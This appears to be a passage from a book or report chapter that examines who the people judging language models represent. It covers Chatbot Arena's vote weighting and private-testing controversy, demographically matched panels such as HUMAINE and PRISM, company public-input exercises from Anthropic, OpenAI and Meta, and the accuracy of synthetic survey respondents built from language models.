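Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which InstructGPT's reward model also uses. In this model, the difference between two chatbots' strengths is the log odds that one beats the other. The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, so it weights each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of appearing, as the company with 50 raters from each group did in the earlier example. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's current policy, says that the scores "remain unbiased" however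 Arena sets those chances. That is true of the choice of models, which Arena controls, but Arena can't weight voters in the same way because it doesn't know anyone's chance of visiting the site.

Arena also tells visitors in its FAQ, "The more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes." More votes do make the scores more precise, but by Meng's formula they make the ranking more representative of other people only if they bring in voters who were missing. Since Arena invites people to vote as often as they like, its most frequent visitors have the most influence.

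Chiang and colleagues proposed a check for suspicious voters. It compares each new voter's choices with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flags anyone whose choices differ by more than chance would explain. This should catch a program that votes at random or always for one company's models. Like quality checks on annotators, it might also flag sincere people with unusual tastes.

Some evidence suggests that rankings can stay stable when the voters change. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, and in 14 pairs that met often in both years it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became stricter over time, and people who arrived later were stricter from their first recorded vote, probably because better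 models had raised everyone's expectations. Yet among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. A company can therefore put more trust in Arena's order than in its share of satisfied voters. But the study compares earlier visitors to Arena with later ones, and both groups may differ from the public in the same ways.

### Testing 27 versions in private

In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 did very well on Arena, but the model on the leaderboard was not the one people could download. Arena explained that Meta had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes and added the downloadable version.

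Singh and colleagues found that this was part of a wider practice. Companies could test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena under code names, then publish only the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 versions from Meta and 10 from Google in votes they collected from the site between January and March 2025. They identified the makers by asking the models who had built them, which is an imperfect method. The abstract of the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* refers only to "one provider".

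A company that publishes only the best of several scores benefits from chance. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the gap could easily be chance, as Arena said in its reply. With margins that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

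The size of the effect in practice is disputed. On the Elo scale that Arena's scores follow, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of decisive votes, and an 11-point lead about 52%. Singh and colleagues give two figures for their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new visitors judge the released model.

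Fresh votes remove the luck, but not the advantage of having picked, from many versions, the one that Arena's visitors like best. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. Arena replied that any large gain must come from a better model, and that a benchmark should help companies find their best one. This is a good defence if the visitors have the same tastes as the model's eventual users. If they don't, each round of private testing moves the model closer to the visitors' preferences and possibly further from everyone else's. Willison was disappointed that the site's first public response did not address companies' freedom to choose among hidden scores.

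Companies can also learn from the conversations. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data. The prompts are partly predictable, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 were repeated word for word the next month. To test how much such data might help, the researchers trained three versions of a model on different amounts of it and compared each with a Llama model on 500 difficult Arena prompts. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The 70% version did slightly worse than the one without Arena data on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Arena pointed out that a language model had judged the comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would have reacted. It does suggest that a model can get much better at answering the kinds of questions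 Arena's visitors ask without gaining general knowledge.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on the people and prompts from when it was active. If it left before the rise in Russian prompts, its rank is weak evidence of how Russian speakers would rate it now.

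Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies. The two sides also disagree less than their statements suggest. Arena complained that the critics had put open models' share of its data at 8.8%, and said the real figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% counts only fully open-source models. The critics' figure is 38.6% if it also includes models with public weights.

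### Arena's present rules

Arena has adopted some of the critics' proposals. It now keeps a public list of retired models. If a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Companies that want a score on launch day must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release.

Singh and colleagues had called for two larger changes, limiting the number of private versions and publishing every score. Under Arena's policy of 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies could test multiple versions of a model "subject to our system's constraints" and received the results privately. The current policy keeps both rules and states no maximum number of versions. The ranking is better protected against lucky scores than it was in early 2025, but companies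 can still tune their models to the preferences of the site's visitors.

None of these rules is about who the visitors are. Even if every company entered one model and published every score, Arena's ranking would still come from the people who choose to use it.

### Panels with known members

To find out whether different people would rank the models differently, researchers have to record who the judges are. PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, includes this information for 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held about 8,000 conversations with 21 models. The models' ranking depended on which participants the researchers counted and what the conversations were about.

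HUMAINE does the same on a larger scale in two countries. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Prolific paid 23,404 participants £9 an hour to compare 28 models. Participants chose their own topics, sent each message to two anonymous models at once and had to continue for at least three turns. They then picked an overall winner and compared the models on four qualities, such as communication style.

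The 22 groups are six age groups, eight ethnic groups and eight political groups, not combinations of these traits, so one person can belong to several. At least half the groups of each kind are defined separately for Britain and the United States. Prolific recruited roughly equal numbers for each group, which gives good coverage, and then used post-stratification to restore the population's proportions.

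The calculation gives each model a general level of skill, plus a bonus or penalty for each age, ethnic and political group. To get the population's ranking, it averages the bonuses using each group's share of the population. Suppose a model has a bonus of 0.3 among the young, 0 among the middle-aged and −0.3 among the old, who make up 30%, 30% and 40% of adults. The average is

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × (−0.3) = −0.03.

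After the study's scaling, this lowers the model's chance of beating an average rival from 50% to about 49%. Reweighting changes little here because the sample's age groups were already close to their shares of the population. The method also assumes that the bonuses for different groups can be added together, so it would miss a model's appeal to older Black Americans if the model didn't also appeal to older people or Black Americans in general.

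Age made the most difference to the rankings. A model's place within an age group differed from its overall place by 2.8 ranks on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium dropped from first among Americans aged 18 to 34 to fifth among those aged 55 and over, and from second to tenth between the same age groups in Britain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among older people and came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the top model by the study's estimate.

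The shifts in rank call for some caution because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so small changes can move them several places. Dividing participants into random groups, as Orlikowski and colleagues did with annotators, would show how much movement to expect from chance. The effect of age could also come from what people ask about rather than from their taste. If younger people ask for help with essays and older people ask about their health, the two groups are testing the models on different tasks. The difference matters to a company whose customers are mostly over 55 whatever its cause, but a developer who wants to know why older people prefer Gemini would have to give both groups the same prompts.

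People found some qualities much harder to compare than others. Ties made up 10% of the votes for overall winner but 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. Most everyday conversations give a model no chance to do anything dangerous, so even a perfectly representative panel would learn little about safety from them.

### Quotas on an opt-in panel

HUMAINE, written by Prolific employees, criticises Arena for relying on people who selected themselves. Prolific supplied HUMAINE's participants and sells access to the same panel. The panel's members also selected themselves, and quotas don't turn an opt-in panel into a probability sample. HUMAINE's advantage is that Prolific knows its participants' age, ethnicity and politics and can correct the proportions of these groups in the sample.

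The Household Pulse survey began with a random selection of households and weighted its answers by age, sex, race, education and household size, but its estimate was still 14 points off. HUMAINE starts with volunteers and adjusts for politics but not for sex or education. Its researchers describe the source of the political weights as census data. Bradley and colleagues note that American census agencies are not allowed to ask about political preference and that there are no undisputed figures for party support, so these weights must come from some other source.

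HUMAINE's errors aren't necessarily as large as the vaccine surveys'. People who join panels may well prefer the same chatbots as other people their age, even if they differ in whether they get vaccinated. But people who earn money online have probably used chatbots more than average, and experience could affect which answers they like. The 95.6% probability accounts for chance in who took part from the panel, but not for differences between the panel and the public.

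Quotas also apply to everyone recruited, including people whose answers may later be excluded. t'Serstevens, Cerina and Piccillo (2024), in *Fake News Detection via Wisdom of Synthetic & Representative Crowds*, recruited Americans through Lucid, another supplier of online participants, to judge the accuracy of 5,513 tweets about the pandemic. They set quotas for sex and age and recruited 5,154 people. Only 2,196 passed the attention checks, and 2,030 remained in the final analysis. If careful people differ from careless ones in their opinions, removing three-fifths of the sample can undo some of what the quotas achieved.

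The same study shows that researchers who reweight a panel must decide whom it should represent. t'Serstevens and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how different kinds of people would judge each tweet, then combined the predictions to represent different crowds. Democrats shared less fake news than the average user when the crowd represented the whole country, but Republicans did when it represented only Republicans. Better sampling would make these results more precise, but researchers would still have to choose which crowd should define fake news.

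A company that wants to know what the public prefers could use a panel like the one Ipsos recruits by post. A thousand people drawn at random would give a margin of error of about 3 points for a single pair of models, before allowing for those who decline. That is far too few people to rank 28 models, which form 378 pairs, but enough to check whether a handful of results from HUMAINE's or Arena's larger samples are biased in one direction. Meng recommends giving small, high-quality sources much more weight than their size suggests when combining them with large, self-selected ones.

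### When volunteers are the right sample

Meng stresses that data can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. Arena's votes are good evidence about people who like to compare chatbots, even though they are poor evidence about the British and American public. A company releasing a model to people who like to compare chatbots would learn more from Arena than from a census-matched panel that includes many people who rarely use AI. Active users, one of the rival publics that Dai distinguishes, are often the public a product team cares about.

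Volunteers are also a good choice when they make up most of the population. If 80% of a firm's employees rate its new assistant, the middle term of Meng's formula is √(0.2/0.8) = 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.05, ten times the one in the election example, then produces an error of only

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125,

or about 1.3 points. If 1% of employees had responded and the correlation were the same, the error would be about 25 points. The firm would do better to persuade more of its staff to answer than to adjust the replies of a few enthusiasts.

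Even when active users are the right population, those who vote may not be typical of them. A company can reduce this problem by inviting a random sample of its users to compare two replies and recording how many decline. It can then check whether voters use the product as often, and for the same tasks, as those who didn't vote.

The choice between Arena and HUMAINE therefore depends on who a company's customers are. Arena runs a separate leaderboard for building websites, and its voters come to Arena to build one. HUMAINE's participants seldom ask for technical help. A company that sells a tool to web developers should probably trust Arena's volunteers, and one that makes an assistant for pensioners should look at how HUMAINE's participants aged 55 and over voted.

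## Public-input exercises: when companies ask a sample how AI should behave

Voters on Arena and HUMAINE compare models that companies have already built. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have also asked samples of people what rules a model should follow, or how it should answer questions that depend on values. These exercises come closer than any other use of human judgement in AI to Coyne's authority model, in which the people asked act as a small legislature. How close each exercise came depends on who could take part, how the organisers combined the answers, and who made the final decision.

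### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. The company writes a list of principles, known as a constitution, and a model uses them in place of human annotators to choose the better answer in each pair. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to supply the principles instead.

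The researchers defined the public as adults in the United States. PureSpectrum, a survey company, recruited 1,002 people to match that population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not match on race because they depended on the company's demographic tools. They also accepted only people who had read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. At best, then, the sample represented Americans who already followed the subject a little. The researchers assumed the filter would do little harm, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but about four in ten had not, and chatbots may affect those people too.

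Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements by agreeing, disagreeing or passing. They had to vote 30 times before adding a statement of their own. The researchers provided 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and demands that a constitution could not meet, such as that the AI should report illegal activity.

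To choose among these, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants by how they had voted and found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. A statement's score is the share of group A that agrees with it multiplied by the share of group B that does:

GAC = P(agree | A) × P(agree | B).

Suppose that 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, while 75% of both groups agree with another. The first statement has slightly more supporters overall, but it scores 0.45 and the second scores 0.56. The measure stops a majority from outvoting a minority if the minority is large enough for the software to treat it as a group. The software would probably have counted a dozen blind participants who all wanted the same thing as members of the two larger groups.

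The lowest score among the included statements was 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in each group if the two groups agree at the same rate. The researchers let the length of the list determine this cutoff, taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas. They matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution because they thought training was more likely to work with a list of similar length. They then merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most friendly".

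Finally, they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The "Public" model used the participants' rules, and the "Standard" model used the ones Anthropic had written for Claude. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on serving people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

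The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and school mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. On one rating they differed by 22 Elo points, which means one model would win about 53% of comparisons, but the paper uses both "harmfulness" and "harmlessness" for this rating, so it is unclear which model did better. The Public model was less biased in all nine categories of a social bias test. The constitution is the likely cause, since nothing else differed. This doesn't show that it mattered who wrote the constitution, because one written by three employees with the same emphasis on impartiality and disability might have reduced bias as much.

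A more surprising result came from a test of how closely a model's political opinions match those that Americans give in polls. The Public model was 2 to 3 points further from every political group than the Standard model was. Huang and colleagues think this is because the Public model more often declined to give an opinion. The participants were chosen to resemble the American population, but they had asked for an impartial chatbot rather than one that resembled them.

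Raters from Surge, not the participants, compared the two models, so it is unknown whether the participants would have recognised their own rules in the result. The participants' votes determined most of the rules' content, but the researchers decided how many rules to keep and how to word them, and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. The paper describes no obligation on Anthropic to use the rules in its products.

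### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. To find out whether people agreed with it, the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI called the group diverse, did not claim that it matched any population, and listed selection bias among the study's limits.

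Each participant saw 5 to 20 invented requests, such as a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, and ranked four possible answers to each. Participants did not read the whole Spec. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that they largely agreed with the Spec.

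The figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The ranker was trained on human preference data, which OpenAI says probably influenced how it interpreted the rules, so it may have favoured popular answers regardless of the Spec. People can also prefer the same answer for different reasons, so a shared ranking doesn't show that they approve of the rule behind it.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an automated system each turned them into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. According to LLMBase, a site that summarises AI news, two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt would have allowed tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI explained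 that participants had judged single answers without considering wider dangers such as large-scale political persuasion.

That is a good reason to discount someone's evidence, but OpenAI's own design caused the gap. OpenAI could have described the danger to the participants and asked them again. It acknowledges that it didn't check any of its final proposals with them either, and says that larger changes will need more deliberation.

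*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on why people had preferred particular answers, contains about 15,000 criteria that the participants wrote or rated for 986 requests. Many of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out religious commentary unless asked, and another is that it should include the Islamic context. The researchers also released a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per request, and warned that it often reflects the dominant views in their pool. The shorter version is easier to apply to a model, but readers need the full one to see what the participants disagreed about.

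### A weekend of discussion for Meta

Participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises did not talk to each other, but those in Meta's did. In October 2023, Meta and James Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford held a Deliberative Poll on chatbots, using the format that Lafont criticised. Fishkin also contributed to the report on the poll, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024).

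Meta chose Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for its Deliberative Poll because it has many users there. These polls normally start with a random sample, but the polling company YouGov recruited participants for this one from its opt-in panels. It surveyed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. YouGov invited 3,974 of them and kept the other 1,502 as a control group to answer the questions without joining the discussions. About 9% of those surveyed, 1,545 people, attended.

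Participants spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals in small video groups moderated by software, and questioned panels of experts. The proposals covered issues such as whether a chatbot must tell users it is a bot, and whether users may have romantic relationships with a chatbot. Participants rated each proposal before and after the discussions.

YouGov weighted the answers by age, gender and education, and in the United States also by race. Chang and colleagues called the participants "highly representative" and said the results applied to each country's general population. One of their figures casts doubt on this. Before the discussions, 59.5% of the American participants said they had used ChatGPT or something similar. Seven months earlier, according to the figure Anthropic's researchers used, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. Use was growing fast, but probably not fast enough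 for 59.5% of all Americans to have used such a tool by then.

The results may be skewed if the participants' experience with chatbots was not typical of the population, because people who had never used one were more cautious and much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. The two groups' views moved closer over the weekend, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The control group can't correct for this, because its members had also said they wanted to attend. Comparing them with the participants can show what the discussion changed, but not how people who volunteer for such events differ from people who don't.

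The results were advisory. Meta wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that it wanted public feedback "to complement the input we receive from experts, academics and other stakeholders".

Meta and five other companies, including Microsoft and Cohere, supported a similar forum in November 2025. Its 503 participants, from the United States and India, discussed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. They favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were more open to medical or financial uses if they could approve an action before the agent completed it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the event as putting "everyday people at the center of decisions about AI agents", but the companies' own statements are more modest. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of areas the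 company already focused on, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarises the findings without naming any product that changed because of them.

### Community Alignment

Meta's researchers have also collected people's preferences as training data. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons, each time choosing the best of four answers. The researchers instructed them to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value, which in Coyne's terms makes them a source of evidence. The dataset, Community Alignment, is public.

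The researchers wanted the annotators in each country to match that country's generative AI users on age, gender, education and ethnicity, and gave a data-labelling company targets to meet. The company fell far short of them. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and 74% were under 35. Annotators over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. All annotators needed some English, because the instructions were in English and reviewers had to be able to read their explanations.

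The researchers then ran a second round of recruitment to reach the missing groups. From the enlarged pool, they picked 2,215 annotators who were roughly balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, using an algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues designed for citizens' assemblies. The algorithm was meant to distribute seats fairly among volunteers, but these annotators had already done the work, so here it served only to make the sample more like the population. The balanced group still didn't match the population on education, since about 77% of its American members had completed some form of higher education, almost the same as before. Zhang and colleagues therefore avoid calling the group "representative", although PRISM had used the word for samples matched on the same three traits.

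They also had YouGov survey 15,000 people in the same five countries, matched on education and region as well. Participants chose among prepared answers that reflected different values. To someone struggling with a loss, for instance, a chatbot could offer the comfort of faith or say that healing takes time. In every country, people's choices ranged widely between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of the American participants' preferences.

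If a company shows annotators four answers from such models, a religious annotator may have to choose between four secular ones, and the data will record a secular preference. Even a perfectly representative panel would have this problem. Zhang and colleagues addressed it by asking a single model for several answers "that represent diverse values". The share of four-answer sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. In its study, OpenAI similarly generated three of the four answers from different points of view.

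### Influence without authority

| Exercise | Which population the sample resembled | What the answers affected | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | American adults who knew of generative AI, on four traits | Most of the rules for an experimental model | The researchers and Anthropic |
| Collective alignment | None claimed | Some of the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
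| Meta's 2023 forum | Adults in four countries, after weighting, but probably with more experience of chatbots | Advice to Meta | Meta |
| Community Alignment | Five countries on age, gender and ethnicity, in the balanced group | A public dataset | Anyone who trains a model on it |

The samples that most closely resembled a population did not have the most influence. YouGov's survey of 15,000 people matched its populations on the most traits, but its respondents decided nothing. OpenAI's participants had the most direct effect on a product's rules, although they matched no population in particular. Collective Constitutional AI came nearest to giving participants authority, because the organisers told them that their statements would become rules for a chatbot and then trained one on those statements. That authority covered only one experiment. In Lafont's terms, none of the four groups could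 bind anyone, and nobody outside them had agreed to be bound.

Critics can therefore object that these exercises make a company's rules appear to have public consent while giving the public no power. Coyne's worry about responsibility laundering is a version of this objection, and some of the companies' language gives critics grounds for it. In 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaviour is shaped. But a thousand people are a tiny fraction of humanity, and they do not control the Spec if OpenAI's staff can reject their proposals.

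Huang and colleagues wrote that they took seriously the responsibility of "potentially invoking democratic legitimacy", and they tried not to present their participants' input as the will of the American public. OpenAI lists legitimacy among its unsolved problems, partly because automated steps are hard for people to follow. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* argues that quick public input is better than waiting, because companies are already releasing agents and settling by default how they should behave. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues for deliberation on the grounds that people affected by a policy should have the right to discuss its contents and understand the reasons for it.

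These are good arguments for holding the exercises. A company that asks a thousand people will probably write better rules than one that asks nobody, even if it ignores some of what they say. But the arguments don't answer the charge about legitimacy, because being consulted is different from having a say in the decision. Under the Stanford standard, companies should also explain their decisions, as well as listen. OpenAI partly met this standard by publishing proposals it had turned down and explaining why. Readers can't tell from Meta's summary of the 2025 forum which of the participants' views the company accepted.

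### What another sample would have decided

Each of these exercises is a single case, so it can't show how much the result depended on who happened to take part. For Collective Constitutional AI, a rough estimate is possible. If all 38,252 votes went to the 275 surviving statements, each statement received about 139 on average, or 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. For a statement that 85% of each group supports, the standard error of the consensus score is

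√(0.85² × 0.85 × 0.15/90 + 0.85² × 0.85 × 0.15/49) ≈ 0.05,

which gives a margin of error of about 0.11 either way. The cut-off was 0.723 and the median statement scored 0.70, so a good many statements probably finished close enough to the line for another thousand people from the same source to have reversed the outcome. Whether the resulting model would have behaved any differently is unknown, because the researchers trained only one model on the public's rules.

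Hitzig and colleagues came closest to trying a second sample. They asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new people, from 31 countries, to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Both groups preferred the answer that scored higher on the original participants' criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The newcomers evidently shared some of the first group's tastes, but they too had volunteered, and they ranked answers rather than writing criteria. One request came from a parent who wanted to talk to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", and the short list of criteria included affirming that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. A thousand people from countries where most of the population disapproves of such relationships would be very unlikely to choose that criterion.

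Meta's forum gives some idea of how much the choice of country matters, because four national samples discussed the same proposals. Over a weekend of information and argument, the share of participants who thought that AI had a positive impact rose from 78% to 82% in the Brazilian sample and from 50% to 54% in the American one. The gap between them stayed at about 28 points.

Differences between samples from the same country would be easy to study, because Huang and colleagues published their participants' anonymised votes. Anyone could divide the 1,002 people at random, derive a constitution from each half and count the rules that appear in only one. This would show how much the rules depend on who happened to be sampled, but not what Americans who had never heard of generative AI would have asked for.

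## Language models as stand-ins for human respondents and evaluators

A company that wants to survey Americans who have never heard of generative AI has to find them and persuade them to take part. It would be cheaper to describe such a person to a language model and record the model's answer. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that survey organisations, market-research firms and startups now build these synthetic respondents from real people's data. Developers also use language models as judges, which score or rank other models' answers in place of human evaluators.

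### How to make one, and how to score it

Researchers create most synthetic respondents by giving a language model a short profile of a person. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) presents the profile as an interview that gives the person's country, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, followed by a survey question with fixed options. Researchers can then record the probability the model assigns to each option, or have it answer many times and count the results.

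Some researchers give the model much more than a profile by building a digital twin from a real person's interviews or earlier survey answers. Others retrain the model on text from one group, as with OpinionGPT, which was trained on Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman. *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans’ Distributional Responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) asks the model to predict what share of people will choose each option, rather than to simulate individuals.

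Whichever method researchers use, it produces percentages that they can compare with a real survey. Da Silva and colleagues measure the difference with the earth mover's distance, which is the sum of the gaps between the two sets of cumulative shares. They divide it by one less than the number of options so that it runs from 0 to 1.

| | Very happy | Quite happy | Not very happy | Not at all happy |
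|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 30% | 50% | 15% | 5% |
| Model | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% |

The cumulative shares are 30%, 80% and 95% in the survey and 10%, 90% and 100% in the model, so the distance is (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05)/3 ≈ 0.12. With the options numbered from 1 to 4, the average answer is 1.95 in the survey and 2.00 in the model. The averages are close even though the model's share of "very happy" answers is only a third of the survey's and none of its answers fall in the unhappiest category.

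### Silicon samples and OpinionQA

Lisa Argyle and colleagues popularised the use of language models as stand-ins for human respondents in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They argued that a model given suitable descriptions of people could reproduce the spread of answers in a population, and called the result a "silicon sample".

In the same year, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, introduced OpinionQA, which uses questions from American opinion polls to measure how close a model's answers are to those of different groups. The match varied with education, religion and social class, according to the summary in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026). The answers of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models were closest to those of groups like the company's annotators. This would be consistent with an influence from the contractors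 behind InstructGPT, who were young and highly educated, but it doesn't prove one. Telling a model whom to imitate improved the match only to a limited extent.

Santurkar and colleagues found that models' answers varied less than people's. Williams and colleagues note that this is especially a problem in models trained to follow instructions. A likely reason is that the last stage of RLHF pushes a model towards the majority's answer. Occhipinti and colleagues found that describing a rater helped untuned models more consistently than tuned ones. Most commercial chatbots have been tuned, so the models that are easiest to use as respondents may be among the least suitable.

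### When the average is a better guess

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models answered questions on seven subjects, including health, crime and politics, as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, ethnicity, income or employment. Their answers were a less accurate estimate of each group's responses than the survey's overall average. They were also less accurate for ethnic minorities and for people with little education, low incomes or no work than for other groups.

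Describing a group to a model can make its estimate for that group less accurate. Suppose that 50% of all respondents and 55% of graduates support a policy. Guessing 50% for graduates misses by 5 points. A model that correctly predicts higher support among graduates, but puts it at 65%, misses by 10. Even if a model gets the overall average right, its estimate for a group is worse than that average whenever it more than doubles the group's real difference from the average or gets the direction wrong.

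da Silva and colleagues found much the same in the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. They took four questions, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people, and divided the respondents in five countries into as many as 687 small groups. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and several models with public weights, some of them retrained, which gave 164 combinations of model version, question and method of answering. In 157 of these, giving every group the average answer was at least as accurate as the model. Ratto is also one of the authors of *Population Fidelity*, so the two results are not fully independent.

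The comparison slightly favors the average, because the average comes from the survey being predicted, and a company without a survey wouldn't have it. A model could also predict every difference between groups exactly and still do worse than the average if all its answers were ten points too high. To find out whether a model's answers reflect anything about the groups, researchers have to score the differences separately.

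### Right on average, wrong about the groups

da Silva and colleagues score three things. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the model's answers and the survey's, group by group. Adaptability compares how far apart the groups are. It takes the median distance between pairs of groups in the model and in the survey, and divides the smaller figure by the larger. Structure is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances, with negative values counted as zero, so it is high when the same pairs of groups are close together or far apart. The overall score is the cube root of the three multiplied together, which means that a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero.

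Suppose three groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. The table gives the share of each group that says yes. The overall share is 50% in the survey and in all three models.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 40% | 44% | 66% | | | | |
| Flat model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.89 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Exaggerating model | 30% | 38% | 82% | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.76 |
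| Misplacing model | 40% | 66% | 44% | 0.85 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The misplacing model gets the overall average and the amount of difference between groups right, but it swaps B and C. A company that used it to decide which group needed a different product would choose the wrong group, despite the model's seemingly high accuracy of 0.85.

Real models had a similar profile, with a median accuracy of 0.83 and a median structure score of 0.06 across the 164 combinations. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 of them. Most models made the groups too similar, but making the groups more different did not fix the low structure scores. Among the versions that da Silva and colleagues had not retrained, only one of the nine combinations that exaggerated the differences had a structure correlation above 0.1.

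Some of the failure may come from noise in the survey. If a group contains only 30 respondents, the share who say yes has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, and no model could reproduce differences that arose by chance. Noise probably isn't the main explanation, because Ratto used broader groups and also found that models rarely reproduced which groups differed most.

Retraining on survey answers did not solve the problem either. When da Silva and colleagues retrained six models on Mexican answers to other questions, the models moved closer to the average Mexican answer, which on its own would have looked like success, but their overall score for groups within Mexico fell slightly. The models also became worse at matching how far apart those groups were, with the median adaptability score falling from 0.62 to 0.42.

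### Do models exaggerate groups or flatten them?

In a September 2026 Pew Research Center study, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues compared digital twins with high-quality polls. They concluded that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

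*Necessary for What?*, by contrast, found that models made groups look more alike than they are. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but reduced or even reversed differences in their attitudes, most of all between religious and ethnic groups.

A model could make both errors by giving every member of a group the group's most common answer. Suppose that 45% of one group, 55% of a second and 60% of a third support a policy. The model's figures would be 0%, 100% and 100%. The 10-point gap between the first two groups would become 100 points, and the 5-point gap between the second and third would disappear. Real models are seldom this extreme, but a weaker version of the same tendency would exaggerate some differences and erase others.

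Two other studies are consistent with this explanation. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that a model's answers match what a profile would suggest much more closely than the answers of real people with that profile do, because the model applies a few cues from the description with unusual consistency. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found that, in one class of models, the typical standard deviation of answers was between 24% and 59% of the human figure, depending on the model.

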